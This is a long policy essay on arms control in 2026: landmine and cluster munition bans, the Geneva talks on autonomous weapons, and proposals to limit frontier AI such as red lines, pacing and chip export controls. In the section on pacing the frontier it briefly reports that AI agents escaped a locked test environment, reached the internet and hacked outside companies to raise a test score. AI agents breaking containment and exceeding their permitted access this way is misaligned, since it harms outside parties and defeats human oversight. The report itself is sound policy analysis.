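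American policy has also moved towards both weapons. The United States announced at least seven transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024, according to JURIST's *Human Rights Watch calls on nations to strengthen cluster munitions ban*. It also announced two transfers of anti-personnel mines in late 2024. Israel declared in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making cluster munitions, but in September 2025 it signed a three-year contract to produce them for the United States, according to Mines Action Canada's *New report documents continued use, production, and enduring contamination* (2026). In December 2025 the United States voted against the annual UN resolution for the first time, joined only by Russia.

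In August 2026 the State Department told Congress of a plan to send nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Türkiye to Ukraine through Turkish, Bulgarian and American companies. Bulgaria is a party to the ban, so its government will have to decide whether to let a Bulgarian company take part.

The Cluster Munition Monitor lists 18 countries that make cluster munitions or reserve the right to, and none is a party to the ban. It found signs of new production in nine of them, including Poland, Romania and South Korea, which are American allies with large or hostile neighbours. Joining the ban seems to predict restraint far better than the ban's existence does. Some of that difference must come from who chose to join, as with the Arms Trade Treaty, since governments that expected to need the weapon stayed out. But Britain and France, which did join, had used cluster munitions in major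 wars, so their restraint can't be explained entirely by never having wanted them.

### The countries that left

Lithuania became the first country to leave either ban when its withdrawal from the cluster munitions treaty took effect on 6 March 2025. Later that month the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the mine ban, and Finland soon followed. All five countries have since left the mine ban, with Poland's withdrawal the last to take effect, on 20 February 2026.

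The governments cited the "security situation in our region". All five border Russia, which is not bound by either treaty and has used mines heavily in Ukraine. A small country that fears invasion has to slow an attacker until its allies arrive, and mines are a cheap way to do that. Anti-vehicle mines were always lawful, but they are easier to clear if enemy soldiers can approach freely on foot. Ukraine's foreign ministry has complained that Russia's use of mines creates "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor".

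Campaigners reply that the burden falls mainly on the country that lays the mines. Mark Hiznay, an editor of the Landmine Monitor, said that clearing the land afterwards can take "decades and enormous resources" (Landmine Monitor press release, 2025). Tamar Gabelnick, director of the Cluster Munition Coalition, warned that one withdrawal could set off others in a "domino effect" (Cluster Munition Coalition, 2025). The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, praised Lebanon for joining the mine ban despite grave threats to its security (DevelopmentAid, *UN report warns of persistent anti-personnel mine use and urges treaty adherence*, 2026).

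The withdrawing governments have the stronger argument about immediate military need. The NGO studies that questioned the value of mines date from the 1990s, before armies fought over long fortified lines in Ukraine. Hiznay's point about cost is also right, but a government that expects to lose territory without mines may accept decades of clearance. Its choice depends on how likely an invasion is and how much anti-personnel mines would add to other defences, and neither side has settled those questions.

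Gabelnick's domino theory is harder to support. The other four countries had never joined the cluster munitions ban, and all five faced the same threat from Russia. Lithuania's exit from that ban may have made it less embarrassing for the others to leave the landmine ban, but fear of Russia is enough to explain why they left.

Finland plans to acquire about as many landmines as it destroyed after joining the treaty in 2012, which suggests that its withdrawal was more than a precaution. Overton (2026) objects to the plan in *Finland's plan for one million landmines threatens civilians*.

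Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a withdrawal from the mine ban does not take effect while the departing state is at war. In July 2025 it instead announced that it was suspending the treaty until the war ends. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and Canada, the UN and legal experts reject the move. The Landmine Monitor found increasing signs of Ukrainian mine use in 2024–2025, and its 2026 edition confirmed that Ukraine had been using mines.

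The wartime clause was meant to keep the ban in force when governments would be most tempted to break it. In practice, it gave Russia's neighbours a reason to leave early, since a country that waited for an invasion could not lawfully withdraw. Ukraine still used mines, although the clause left it without a legal excuse.

### Both bans at the end of 2026

The cluster munitions treaty held its third review conference in Vientiane, Laos, from 14 to 18 September 2026. CEOBS's *New cluster munition action plan shows continuing momentum on climate and environment* (2026) describes the resulting five-year plan, which gives more attention to environmental harm than earlier plans did. Lithuania is still the only state to have left the treaty, and Vanuatu joined in September 2025, bringing the number of member states back to 112. The treaty's more pressing problem is the heavy use, new production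 and transfer of cluster munitions by states outside it.

The mine ban is in a weaker position. In 2025 and 2026 it lost five parties and gained the Marshall Islands, Tonga and Lebanon. Türk has called on the five to return, but none had by early December. Ukraine's suspension also continues. Most of the treaty's other parties have kept their promises, and many never faced a comparable threat.

### The bans beside the Arms Trade Treaty

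The table below uses the six measures set out at the start, but it can't show which kind of treaty works better in general. Each ban covers a single type of weapon that many armies could replace with something else. The Arms Trade Treaty covers nearly all conventional weapons, including rifles and aircraft that no government would give up. A treaty banning those would probably have had very few parties, so the mine ban's success is little evidence of what a ban on the arms trade would have achieved.

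Destroyed mines are also easier to count than refused arms exports, so some of the apparent difference in results between the mine ban and the Arms Trade Treaty may reflect what outsiders can observe.

| Measure | Arms Trade Treaty | Mine ban | Cluster munitions ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins | 118 parties, including China, France, Germany and Britain, but not the United States or Russia | 162 parties, but not the United States, Russia or China | 112 parties, but not the United States, Russia or China |
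| What it forbids | Transfers in defined cases, such as known use for war crimes or an overriding risk of serious abuse | Use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines | Use, production, stockpiling and transfer of cluster munitions |
| Who judges | The exporting government assesses its own sale | Little to assess, because having or using the weapon is normally a breach | Same as the mine ban |
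| How others find breaches | Annual reports, nearly a third of them private; lawsuits and NGO research | Annual reports, NGO monitoring, and expert missions if a majority of parties agrees | Annual reports, which about half of parties send regularly, and NGO monitoring |
| What behaviour changes | A few halted exports, often under EU or national rules as well | Over 55 million mines destroyed and 32 parties cleared, but Ukraine has used mines | 1.49 million weapons destroyed and no confirmed use by a party |
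| How easily states leave | 90 days' notice without reasons; no party had left by August 2026, though the United States disowned its signature | Six months' notice with reasons, and no exit during a war; five parties have left | Six months' notice with reasons, and no exit during a war; one party has left |

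## The talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to start drafting rules, but did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding. Autonomous weapons are the first case involving AI in which governments and campaigners have had to choose between regulating a weapon and prohibiting it, and most of those who want a treaty now ask for a mix of both.

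### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. A person switches the weapon on, but sensors and software determine what it hits. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) adds that the user will probably not know who or what it will strike, or when or where. The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) worked with a similar definition. Its *Rolling text* (2025) describes a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention.

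A drone that a pilot steers by video is not autonomous in this sense. Neither is software that recommends targets to an officer, even if the officer barely reviews them before approving. The definition therefore excludes much of military AI. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, begins its case for a treaty with a missile that destroyed a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. Iranian authorities counted 168 dead. The article cites a press investigation that blamed out-of-date information in Maven, a targeting system used by the Pentagon. According to the article, people took part in the decision but deferred to the software. A treaty on autonomous weapons would therefore probably not have covered the strike.

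### Forbid some, regulate the rest

Most supporters of a treaty want a two-tier approach. The ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably and those that target people directly. Armies could keep using other autonomous weapons, but with limits on the types of target and on the area, duration, situations and scale of their use. These limits are meant to keep a human operator in control of the force used. Many governments also want rules on testing.

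Suppose an army has a drone that searches for tanks and attacks them without human approval. Under the proposal, the army could send it over an empty stretch of the front for two hours, once tests had shown that its software rarely mistakes a bus for a tank. If a programmer then changed the software to target soldiers on foot, the proposal would ban the drone.

The Arms Trade Treaty has a similar structure, since Article 6 forbids some transfers outright and Article 7 requires a risk assessment for other exports. But Article 6 depends on what an exporter knows about a sale, so it never makes a rifle or a tank unlawful in itself. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would apply no matter who owned them, as the mine ban does. The limits on permitted autonomous weapons would also go further than Article 7, because they would govern what armies do in battle, which the Arms Trade Treaty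 does not regulate.

One of the two proposed prohibitions would add more to existing law than the other. Humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so a weapon whose effects nobody can predict or limit is arguably unlawful today. But soldiers are normally lawful targets, so a rule against letting machines select them would be new, and armies would find it much harder to accept.

Compliance would be harder for outsiders to check than it is with mines, because a permitted drone and a forbidden one may differ only in their code. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a nuclear treaty that banned one of two Russian missiles that looked identical from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons. AI has no comparable physical test, and Fujimoto and Benz do not think current methods for examining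 a neural network's inner workings would convince all experts. Governments would therefore mostly judge their own compliance, as they do under the Arms Trade Treaty.

### From a ban to a mixture

Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of NGOs, launched its campaign in 2013, demanding a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons. In 2019 it set out the elements of a treaty that would combine prohibitions with a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. In its briefing *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), written before the November conference, the coalition now calls for a binding instrument that regulates autonomous weapons and prohibits those designed to attack people.

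It would have been very hard to get governments to accept a total ban, because it would have covered the automatic guns that warships have carried for decades to shoot down incoming missiles, and few navies would give those up. Control Arms had faced the same problem with rifles and asked for conditions rather than a ban from the start. Stop Killer Robots has kept a prohibition at the centre of its proposal, which lets it keep a simple message of the kind Control Arms never found. In November 2026 the website menu above Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* still offered a petition for a treaty "banning killer robots". That slogan is broader than what the campaign now asks for, so a government that dislikes the proposal can attack the slogan instead.

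The coalition also complains that states at the Geneva talks have not dealt with weapons that target people. It says the growing focus on compliance with existing law could draw attention away from the wider principle of human control.

### What the experts agreed in September

After three years of informal meetings, the CCW's members set up the expert group in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 they told it to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group met formally for 30 days over the next three years and adopted its report on 4 September 2026.

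Governments gave their opinions of the report at a preparatory meeting the following week, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, called the outcome "a monumental result". For the first time, the group had agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons. It had also agreed that humanitarian law applies to them, that complying with it requires control and human judgement, and that states should take steps to reduce risks and keep people accountable.

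Other delegates criticized the changes to the text. Brazil said that the final version, unlike all earlier ones, no longer mentioned the need for reliable and predictable weapons whose actions investigators could trace, and that the group had diluted the language on prohibitions. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

Delegates disagreed about whether the two tiers had survived. France and Spain said that they had, while Cuba regretted that the text did not reflect them. Brazil's account helps to reconcile these views, since it suggests that the report probably kept the structure but left the prohibitions with little content beyond existing law. As in the arms trade talks, reluctant powers used the consensus rule to weaken the text for everyone, but this time the text was only a non-binding list of ideas.

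### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's 128 parties met in Geneva on 16 November to decide what to do with the report. Counts of support for a binding treaty differ because they measure different things:

- Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), from the monitoring project of Stop Killer Robots, lists 130 states that have ever expressed general support. Some of them must be outside the CCW, since several of its parties are opposed.
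- The same project counted 76 states, 70 of them CCW parties, that were ready to negotiate on the experts' text. Most had said so before the September cuts, so they had endorsed a stronger text than the one the experts adopted.
- Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots put the number of states supporting a binding instrument at 98.

According to WILPF, the women's peace organisation behind Reaching Critical Will, the number of states ready to negotiate on the text rose from over 40 to over 70 during one week of expert talks in March 2026, after African states joined the call. Support was weaker among the 26 countries that spoke most often that week. Automated Decision Research found that 13 of them favoured a binding instrument, eight did not and five had not declared a position.

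The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules at the conference, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Russia had said in September that humanitarian law already applied in full, that there was no convincing argument for new restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. It accepted the need for human control but wanted each state to decide the form of that control.

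Russia is right that existing law applies, as all the parties agree. But existing law doesn't specify how long a weapon may search for targets on its own or how large an area it may cover, and the proposed rules would fill these gaps. The claim about reducing harm is harder to judge. The ICRC answers that today's most technologically advanced wars have brought widespread devastation and no better outcomes for civilians. That is a fair warning about promises of precision, but it doesn't isolate the effect of autonomy.

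American diplomats were less blunt in September, saying that the experts needed more time to work out how humanitarian law applies to these weapons and when a modified system needs a new review. They suggested a mandate of several years, with more meetings each year and voluntary exchanges about national practice. The legal questions are real, especially for software that changes often, but governments have been discussing the subject for twelve years, and a government that wanted no treaty could also ask for more time.

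Other states also had reservations. India did not want rules to stigmatise new technology or hold back peaceful research. Türkiye told the experts that their text set no new legal standards and must not lead to a binding instrument, according to a United Nations transcript. Singapore sympathised with the aim of a binding treaty but thought a premature one without the states that build these weapons would hardly be effective. The United States had made the same argument about the arms trade in 2009.

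The conference nearly broke down over Russia's objection to the rules of procedure, which forced the cancellation of some formal meetings. Delegates argued over a few words through the last night and finished after 4 a.m. on Saturday. The resulting mandate gives states until 2028 to develop an instrument by consensus and leaves open whether it will be legally binding.

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, called this a mandate to begin drafting and a significant step forward, in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. One diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that the outcome was disappointing "but could have been much worse".

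Governments had previously asked only for elements of an instrument, and now they have to write the instrument itself. But either a treaty or a political declaration with no legal force would satisfy the mandate. Supporters had wanted to argue about which weapons to forbid and which to regulate, but they will spend at least part of the next two years arguing about whether the instrument should be legally binding.

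### Continuing by consensus

If the talks succeed, nearly every major military power will have accepted the result or at least not blocked it. Any of the three main opponents could block an agreement, so the most likely outcome is a declaration or a protocol with loose obligations. A declaration would not be legally binding, and a protocol would bind only the states that chose to accept it, so Russia could join the consensus in 2028 and then decline to be bound by the protocol.

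Supporters of this route can point to a good precedent in the CCW's 1995 protocol, which prohibited blinding laser weapons before their use had become widespread. But autonomous weapons have already reached the battlefield in Ukraine, according to Stop Killer Robots, so governments would be restricting something that armies use and want more of.

The arms trade talks also ran by consensus, but some observers thought that the United States had joined them partly because it didn't want another treaty to go ahead without it. Opponents of rules for autonomous weapons face no comparable pressure. Even some supporters of rules have weakened the threat to move the talks out of the CCW. South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate, warned against such a move in September, and South Korea said that fragmented efforts would be less effective.

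The CCW is also easy to obstruct. Its annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* explains that the meeting's president was nominated on the understanding that the meeting would be shortened in this way.

Article 8 of the convention offers a partial way around a veto. Any party can propose a new protocol, and if a majority (65 or more) agrees, the UN must convene a negotiating conference open to all states. Panama raised this option in September. Seventy parties have said they are ready to negotiate on the experts' text, which would be enough if nearly all of them supported the proposal. But several want to keep Russia and the United States involved, and may not force a conference on them. Article 8 also requires states to adopt a new protocol in the same way as the convention, which they adopted by consensus. A majority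 could therefore start negotiations over Russia's objection, but Russia could argue that it could still veto the resulting protocol.

### A vote in the General Assembly

Supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty avoided the veto by taking their finished text to the General Assembly. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably have enough votes there. If all 130 states that have expressed support voted for it, it would have the votes of just over two-thirds of the Assembly's 193 members.

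Fewer states would join, as happened with the Arms Trade Treaty. Austria, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama and the Philippines would probably join early, since all five called for negotiations in September. The treaty would bind its members fully, but the United States, Russia and Israel would almost certainly stay out, and India and Türkiye probably would too.

The talks on autonomous weapons lack three conditions that were present when the Arms Trade Treaty went to a vote in 2013. Supporters of that treaty had a complete text that most large exporters could accept, while the experts' report of September 2026 is a set of elements with weakened prohibitions. The three governments that blocked the arms trade text had little influence over other countries' votes, but the opponents now include two permanent members of the Security Council. The United States also sponsored the 2013 resolution, after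 securing a text that would not require it to change its laws.

The UN General Assembly could instead convene its own negotiating conference with majority voting, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. That would produce a text, but it would not bring in the main military powers.

Negotiators could produce a text under the new mandate by 2028. If they produced a serious draft and one or two states then blocked it, supporters could take it to the UN General Assembly within days, as supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty did in 2013. Opponents know this history, so they have good reason to keep the draft weak, or to dispute procedure so early that the Assembly has no finished text to vote on. Russia's conduct in November fits that strategy, though Russia may simply have been trying to stop the talks.

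### A separate treaty among willing states

Wan and colleagues, who did their research at an Uppsala University event in April 2026, urge concerned states to stop waiting for consensus and copy the Oslo process, which produced the ban on cluster munitions. They single out four features of that process: states committed to a shared goal before they negotiated, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting and included civil society alongside governments. After the November conference, some observers and former military officers also said states should be prepared to consider a process outside the CCW.

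This route would probably produce the strongest text, because governments that had committed to a goal in advance could include the ban on targeting people, which the expert talks avoided. Stop Killer Robots is open to the idea. It cares more about starting negotiations than about where they take place, and says that states which still value international law must go ahead if others refuse.

A treaty negotiated by invitation would probably have much the same members as one adopted in the General Assembly, perhaps with fewer at first. Brazil, one of the most active supporters of a binding protocol, said in September that the CCW offered the best path. Germany called the CCW the right place for the work, Britain called it uniquely suited, and France wanted a new mandate for the CCW's expert group. All three European governments had joined the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. Some of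 these countries may change their minds if the talks fail in 2028, but inviting them now would risk low attendance.

A separate process would also start with less evidence than the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions had. Landmine campaigners could show governments field data from Cambodia, and supporters of the cluster munitions ban could point to unexploded submunitions in Laos and Lebanon. But after a drone strike, an investigator often can't tell whether a person or a program selected the target. Even the best-known recent case of civilian deaths linked to military AI, at the Minab school, falls outside the definition the treaty would use.

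The Uppsala researchers argue that a treaty's standards spread to states that never signed it, and that the cluster munitions ban has damaged the reputations of those who use the weapons. The ban's record supports this argument only modestly, because the ban has restrained its members far more than other states. A treaty on autonomous weapons would therefore mainly restrain the states that join it, and most of the states that have called for one are not leading producers of these weapons.

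Past agreements suggest that a treaty on autonomous weapons might lack inspections. In a dataset of 128 arms control agreements concluded between 1817 and 2021, nearly 40 per cent had no system of oversight. States created 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade. Routine inspections were unnecessary under the mine ban because NGOs could find and count mines. To monitor autonomous weapons, outsiders would need access to an army's software, or at least to its records of each attack, and no government has offered either.

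A separate treaty would be most likely to change military practice if it won over countries like Britain and France, which have advanced arms industries but were willing to give up cluster munitions. These governments are also the most reluctant to leave the CCW while the United States still takes part.

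## Proposals for international limits on advanced AI

The Geneva talks cover weapons that select their own targets, but not frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The Council of Europe opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. It requires AI systems to be compatible with human rights and democracy but doesn't limit how capable a model can be or who can have one.

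Campaigners and politicians have proposed banning some kinds of advanced AI, while many people in the industry want regulation. The United States and China have introduced export controls, which serve a different purpose from bans or regulation.

### Red lines and a ban on superintelligence

A red line is an AI capability or use that all states would agree to forbid. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign run by the French Center for AI Safety and another NGO, The Future Society, began at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. It asks governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including Nobel laureates, former heads of state and senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

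The campaign leaves the choice of red lines to scientists and diplomats and offers only examples. Some would forbid uses, such as letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. Others would forbid abilities, by barring anyone from deploying a system that helps people develop weapons of mass destruction, and from developing one that copies itself without authorisation or that its operators can't shut down.

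A ban on an AI ability resembles the mine ban more than the Arms Trade Treaty, because it applies no matter who owns the system. But abilities are harder to define than mines. A model can help a biologist a little or a lot, so a red line needs a threshold and an agreed test. AI companies have set thresholds, and the campaign accepts that someone would have to harmonise and strengthen them. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which an international group of experts issued in 2024, would make developers show convincingly that their systems won't cross a red line. Under the Arms Trade Treaty, by contrast, an export can go ahead unless officials find a reason to refuse it.

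Governments will almost certainly miss the campaign's deadline. The organisers had hoped that by the end of 2026 the General Assembly would pass a resolution inviting negotiations, or a group of willing states would launch them. Senior UN officials have backed the idea, including Volker Türk, the human rights chief, who called for agreed red lines in September 2026 (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). But on 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). His request suggests that no agreement was close.

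The campaign's supporters are also individuals and organisations, not governments, whereas Control Arms had the public support of at least three governments on the day it launched. In its first six months, the AI campaign held six workshops in five countries and spoke to diplomats from more than twenty. The same six dangers came up at every workshop, including loss of control, cyberattacks and help with biological or nuclear weapons. This agreement on the dangers is useful, but people who attend a workshop on red lines probably favour them already.

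In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, along with systems that have certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason magazine objected to the bill in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). Any ban on something that doesn't exist yet has this problem, because legislators have to list warning signs and current products may already show some of them. In November, Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

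Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but either ban would still need President Trump's signature. A national law would also leave Chinese companies free to continue at home.

### Pacing the frontier

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two outside companies. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,324 signatures by early August, according to the programmer and blogger Willison (2026).

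The open letter from frontier lab employees asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter, reproduced in full in thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, explains that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company gains by continuing whatever its rivals do, though all of them might prefer that everyone slowed. An agreement can solve the problem only if each company can see that the others are keeping to it.

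Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that companies must slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with an employee's access, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

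*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines American legislation that would require companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises. The government could block risky training. After building a much stronger model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors faster than people can check them.

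Amodei's regulatory plan would keep advanced AI lawful but require companies to meet conditions. He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, since authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. Unlike the Arms Trade Treaty, which sets conditions on transfers, his plan sets conditions on training and testing.

The details of such a law would determine how much it restrains companies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines another proposed American framework, under which a government centre must test each frontier model before release. The centre couldn't block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. The rule would therefore restrain companies only to the extent that the centre had enough staff and equipment to test their models on time.

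### The case against the proposals

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), meaning that an industry was shaping its own regulation to benefit itself. The usual worry is that newcomers can't afford the evaluators and lawyers that established companies can.

According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic suggested in June 2026 that testing be mandatory only for models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, and only if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. This would exempt small start-ups, but a growing one would become subject to the rules just as it became a serious competitor.

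The charge is stronger when applied to the leaders' position. If every company slows by the same amount, the leader keeps its lead. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work without giving up commercial advantage or America's lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition is making AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf wants regulation but doubts that the industry should design or police it. Sacks and Karpf both distrust Amodei's motives, but only Sacks rejects the plan for that reason. A self-interested proposal can still be good, and legislators could adopt the evaluators and the waiting period without letting companies choose either.

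The industry is also divided. The heads of Meta and Nvidia, which sells most of the chips, want to press ahead at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). In September Trump had several executives sign an accord that relies mainly on self-regulation. His administration objects more broadly to international rules. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council on 23 September that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes the meeting as the Council's first specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI.

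### Controls meant for rivals

Governments already restrict some transfers of AI technology. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. These data centres had let Chinese companies use Nvidia chips abroad without importing them. The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

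In a draft of 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad, but not to offer them to foreigners through a website or app. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that technology already public through open-source releases or research papers would be exempt.

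Like the Arms Trade Treaty, these rules rely on lists of goods, licences and officials who assess applications, but their purpose is different. The treaty requires every party to apply the same test to its own sales by judging what the buyer is likely to do. The American rule depends on whether the computing power serves Chinese companies. A Chinese company with an excellent safety record therefore triggers the licence requirement, but a careless one from a friendly country may not. Neither government negotiated its rules with the other or promised to follow the other's. China's commerce ministry says one of its aims is to prevent misuse, which is closer to a common purpose, but China alone would decide what counts as misuse.

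Denying technology to a rival can reduce some dangers by limiting how many developers reach the frontier. Amodei wants to keep American export controls for roughly this reason while also seeking a safety agreement with China, but these aims are in tension. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. One concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put atomic energy under international control, because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China could reasonably see a slowdown on American terms, combined with a ban on chips, in the same way.

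### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). They met again in Washington in September and agreed on two modest steps: a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two governments announced these steps in almost the same words, except that the American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*).

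The leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account said AI should stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) found no such commitment in the written statements.

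The only specific limit on AI that the United States and China share dates from 2024, when their leaders agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. A channel for discussing AI incidents wouldn't limit what either country builds, but it could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if one country's AI agents broke into the other's networks without orders.

### Exporting 10,000 chips

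Researchers who design AI agreements usually start from nuclear, chemical or biological treaties. The Global Call cites the Mine Ban Treaty and the nuclear ban among its precedents, but not the Arms Trade Treaty. These campaigners and researchers do not propose applying the Arms Trade Treaty's tests to AI, so doing so is an inference from the treaty's text.

If a manufacturer wanted to sell 10,000 AI chips to a company that runs data centres abroad, officials could follow the steps of Articles 6 and 7 with few changes. They would refuse the sale if they knew that the buyer would use the chips for any purpose on an agreed list of forbidden ones, such as designing biological weapons. Otherwise they would look at the buyer's owners, customers and past conduct, and consider ways to reduce the risk. They might require the buyer to install the chips in a named building and admit inspectors, or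 require the manufacturer to deliver the chips in batches and stop if something went wrong. If an overriding risk remained, they would refuse the sale.

Trade controls like those in the Arms Trade Treaty can work for AI chips because the chips are physical goods that go to an identifiable buyer. Hatz finds that several proposals treat chips as a chokepoint, much as nuclear agreements treat uranium and plutonium.

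Some of the treaty's gaps would matter more for chips than for rifles. Data centres rent out computing power, so a company that officials never assessed may use the chips to train a model. The rule would have to cover renting as well as shipping. It would also need a list of chips that governments could update quickly, whereas the Arms Trade Treaty ties its main categories to the UN Register as it stood in 2014. The Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group founded in the 1990s, shows the danger of requiring consensus for updates. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports accusations that Russia has blocked attempts to update the group's lists.

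Governments would also have to agree on which harms justify refusing a sale. The Arms Trade Treaty's list came from existing law on genocide, war crimes and human rights. For AI, existing law would cover a buyer who wanted to make biological weapons, but not one who might carelessly lose control of a model.

### Publishing model weights

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Selling a copy to one customer is much like selling chips, but when the weights are published online for anyone to download, there is no buyer to assess.

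Officials could try to assess the public as a whole. If a million people download a model that is good at finding software flaws, some will almost certainly use it for crime, though most won't. Forbidding release whenever officials knew of any future misuse would block nearly every capable model, while requiring them to know of a particular criminal would block almost none. Officials could still weigh total harm against total benefit under an "overriding risk" test, but that is closer to approving a medicine than to licensing a sale, because the evidence would come from tests of the model rather than the buyer's record.

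Mitigation is also weak once a model's weights are published. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but people who have the weights can retrain it to comply. The release also can't be undone. The Arms Trade Treaty encourages governments to reassess a licence when new information arrives, which is useful if some of the weapons haven't been shipped. Publishing weights delivers the whole model at once, so a later reassessment can't stop any of the delivery.

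Open weights are politically harder to restrict than chips. Many developers defend them as part of the tradition of open-source software, which lets people study and improve one another's work. Willison reports that Anthropic declined to sign a 2026 open letter supporting open weights, but said that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that China is courting other countries with open-source AI. China's draft export controls would also simplify licensing for open-source releases.

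### Training a dangerous model at home

A rule modeled on the Arms Trade Treaty would not apply to a company that trains a model in its own country, on chips it already owns, and keeps the weights to itself, because nothing crosses a border and there is no buyer. This would be true even if the model could break into well-defended computer networks and its developers weren't sure they could control it. The treaty has the same gap for rifles made and kept in one country.

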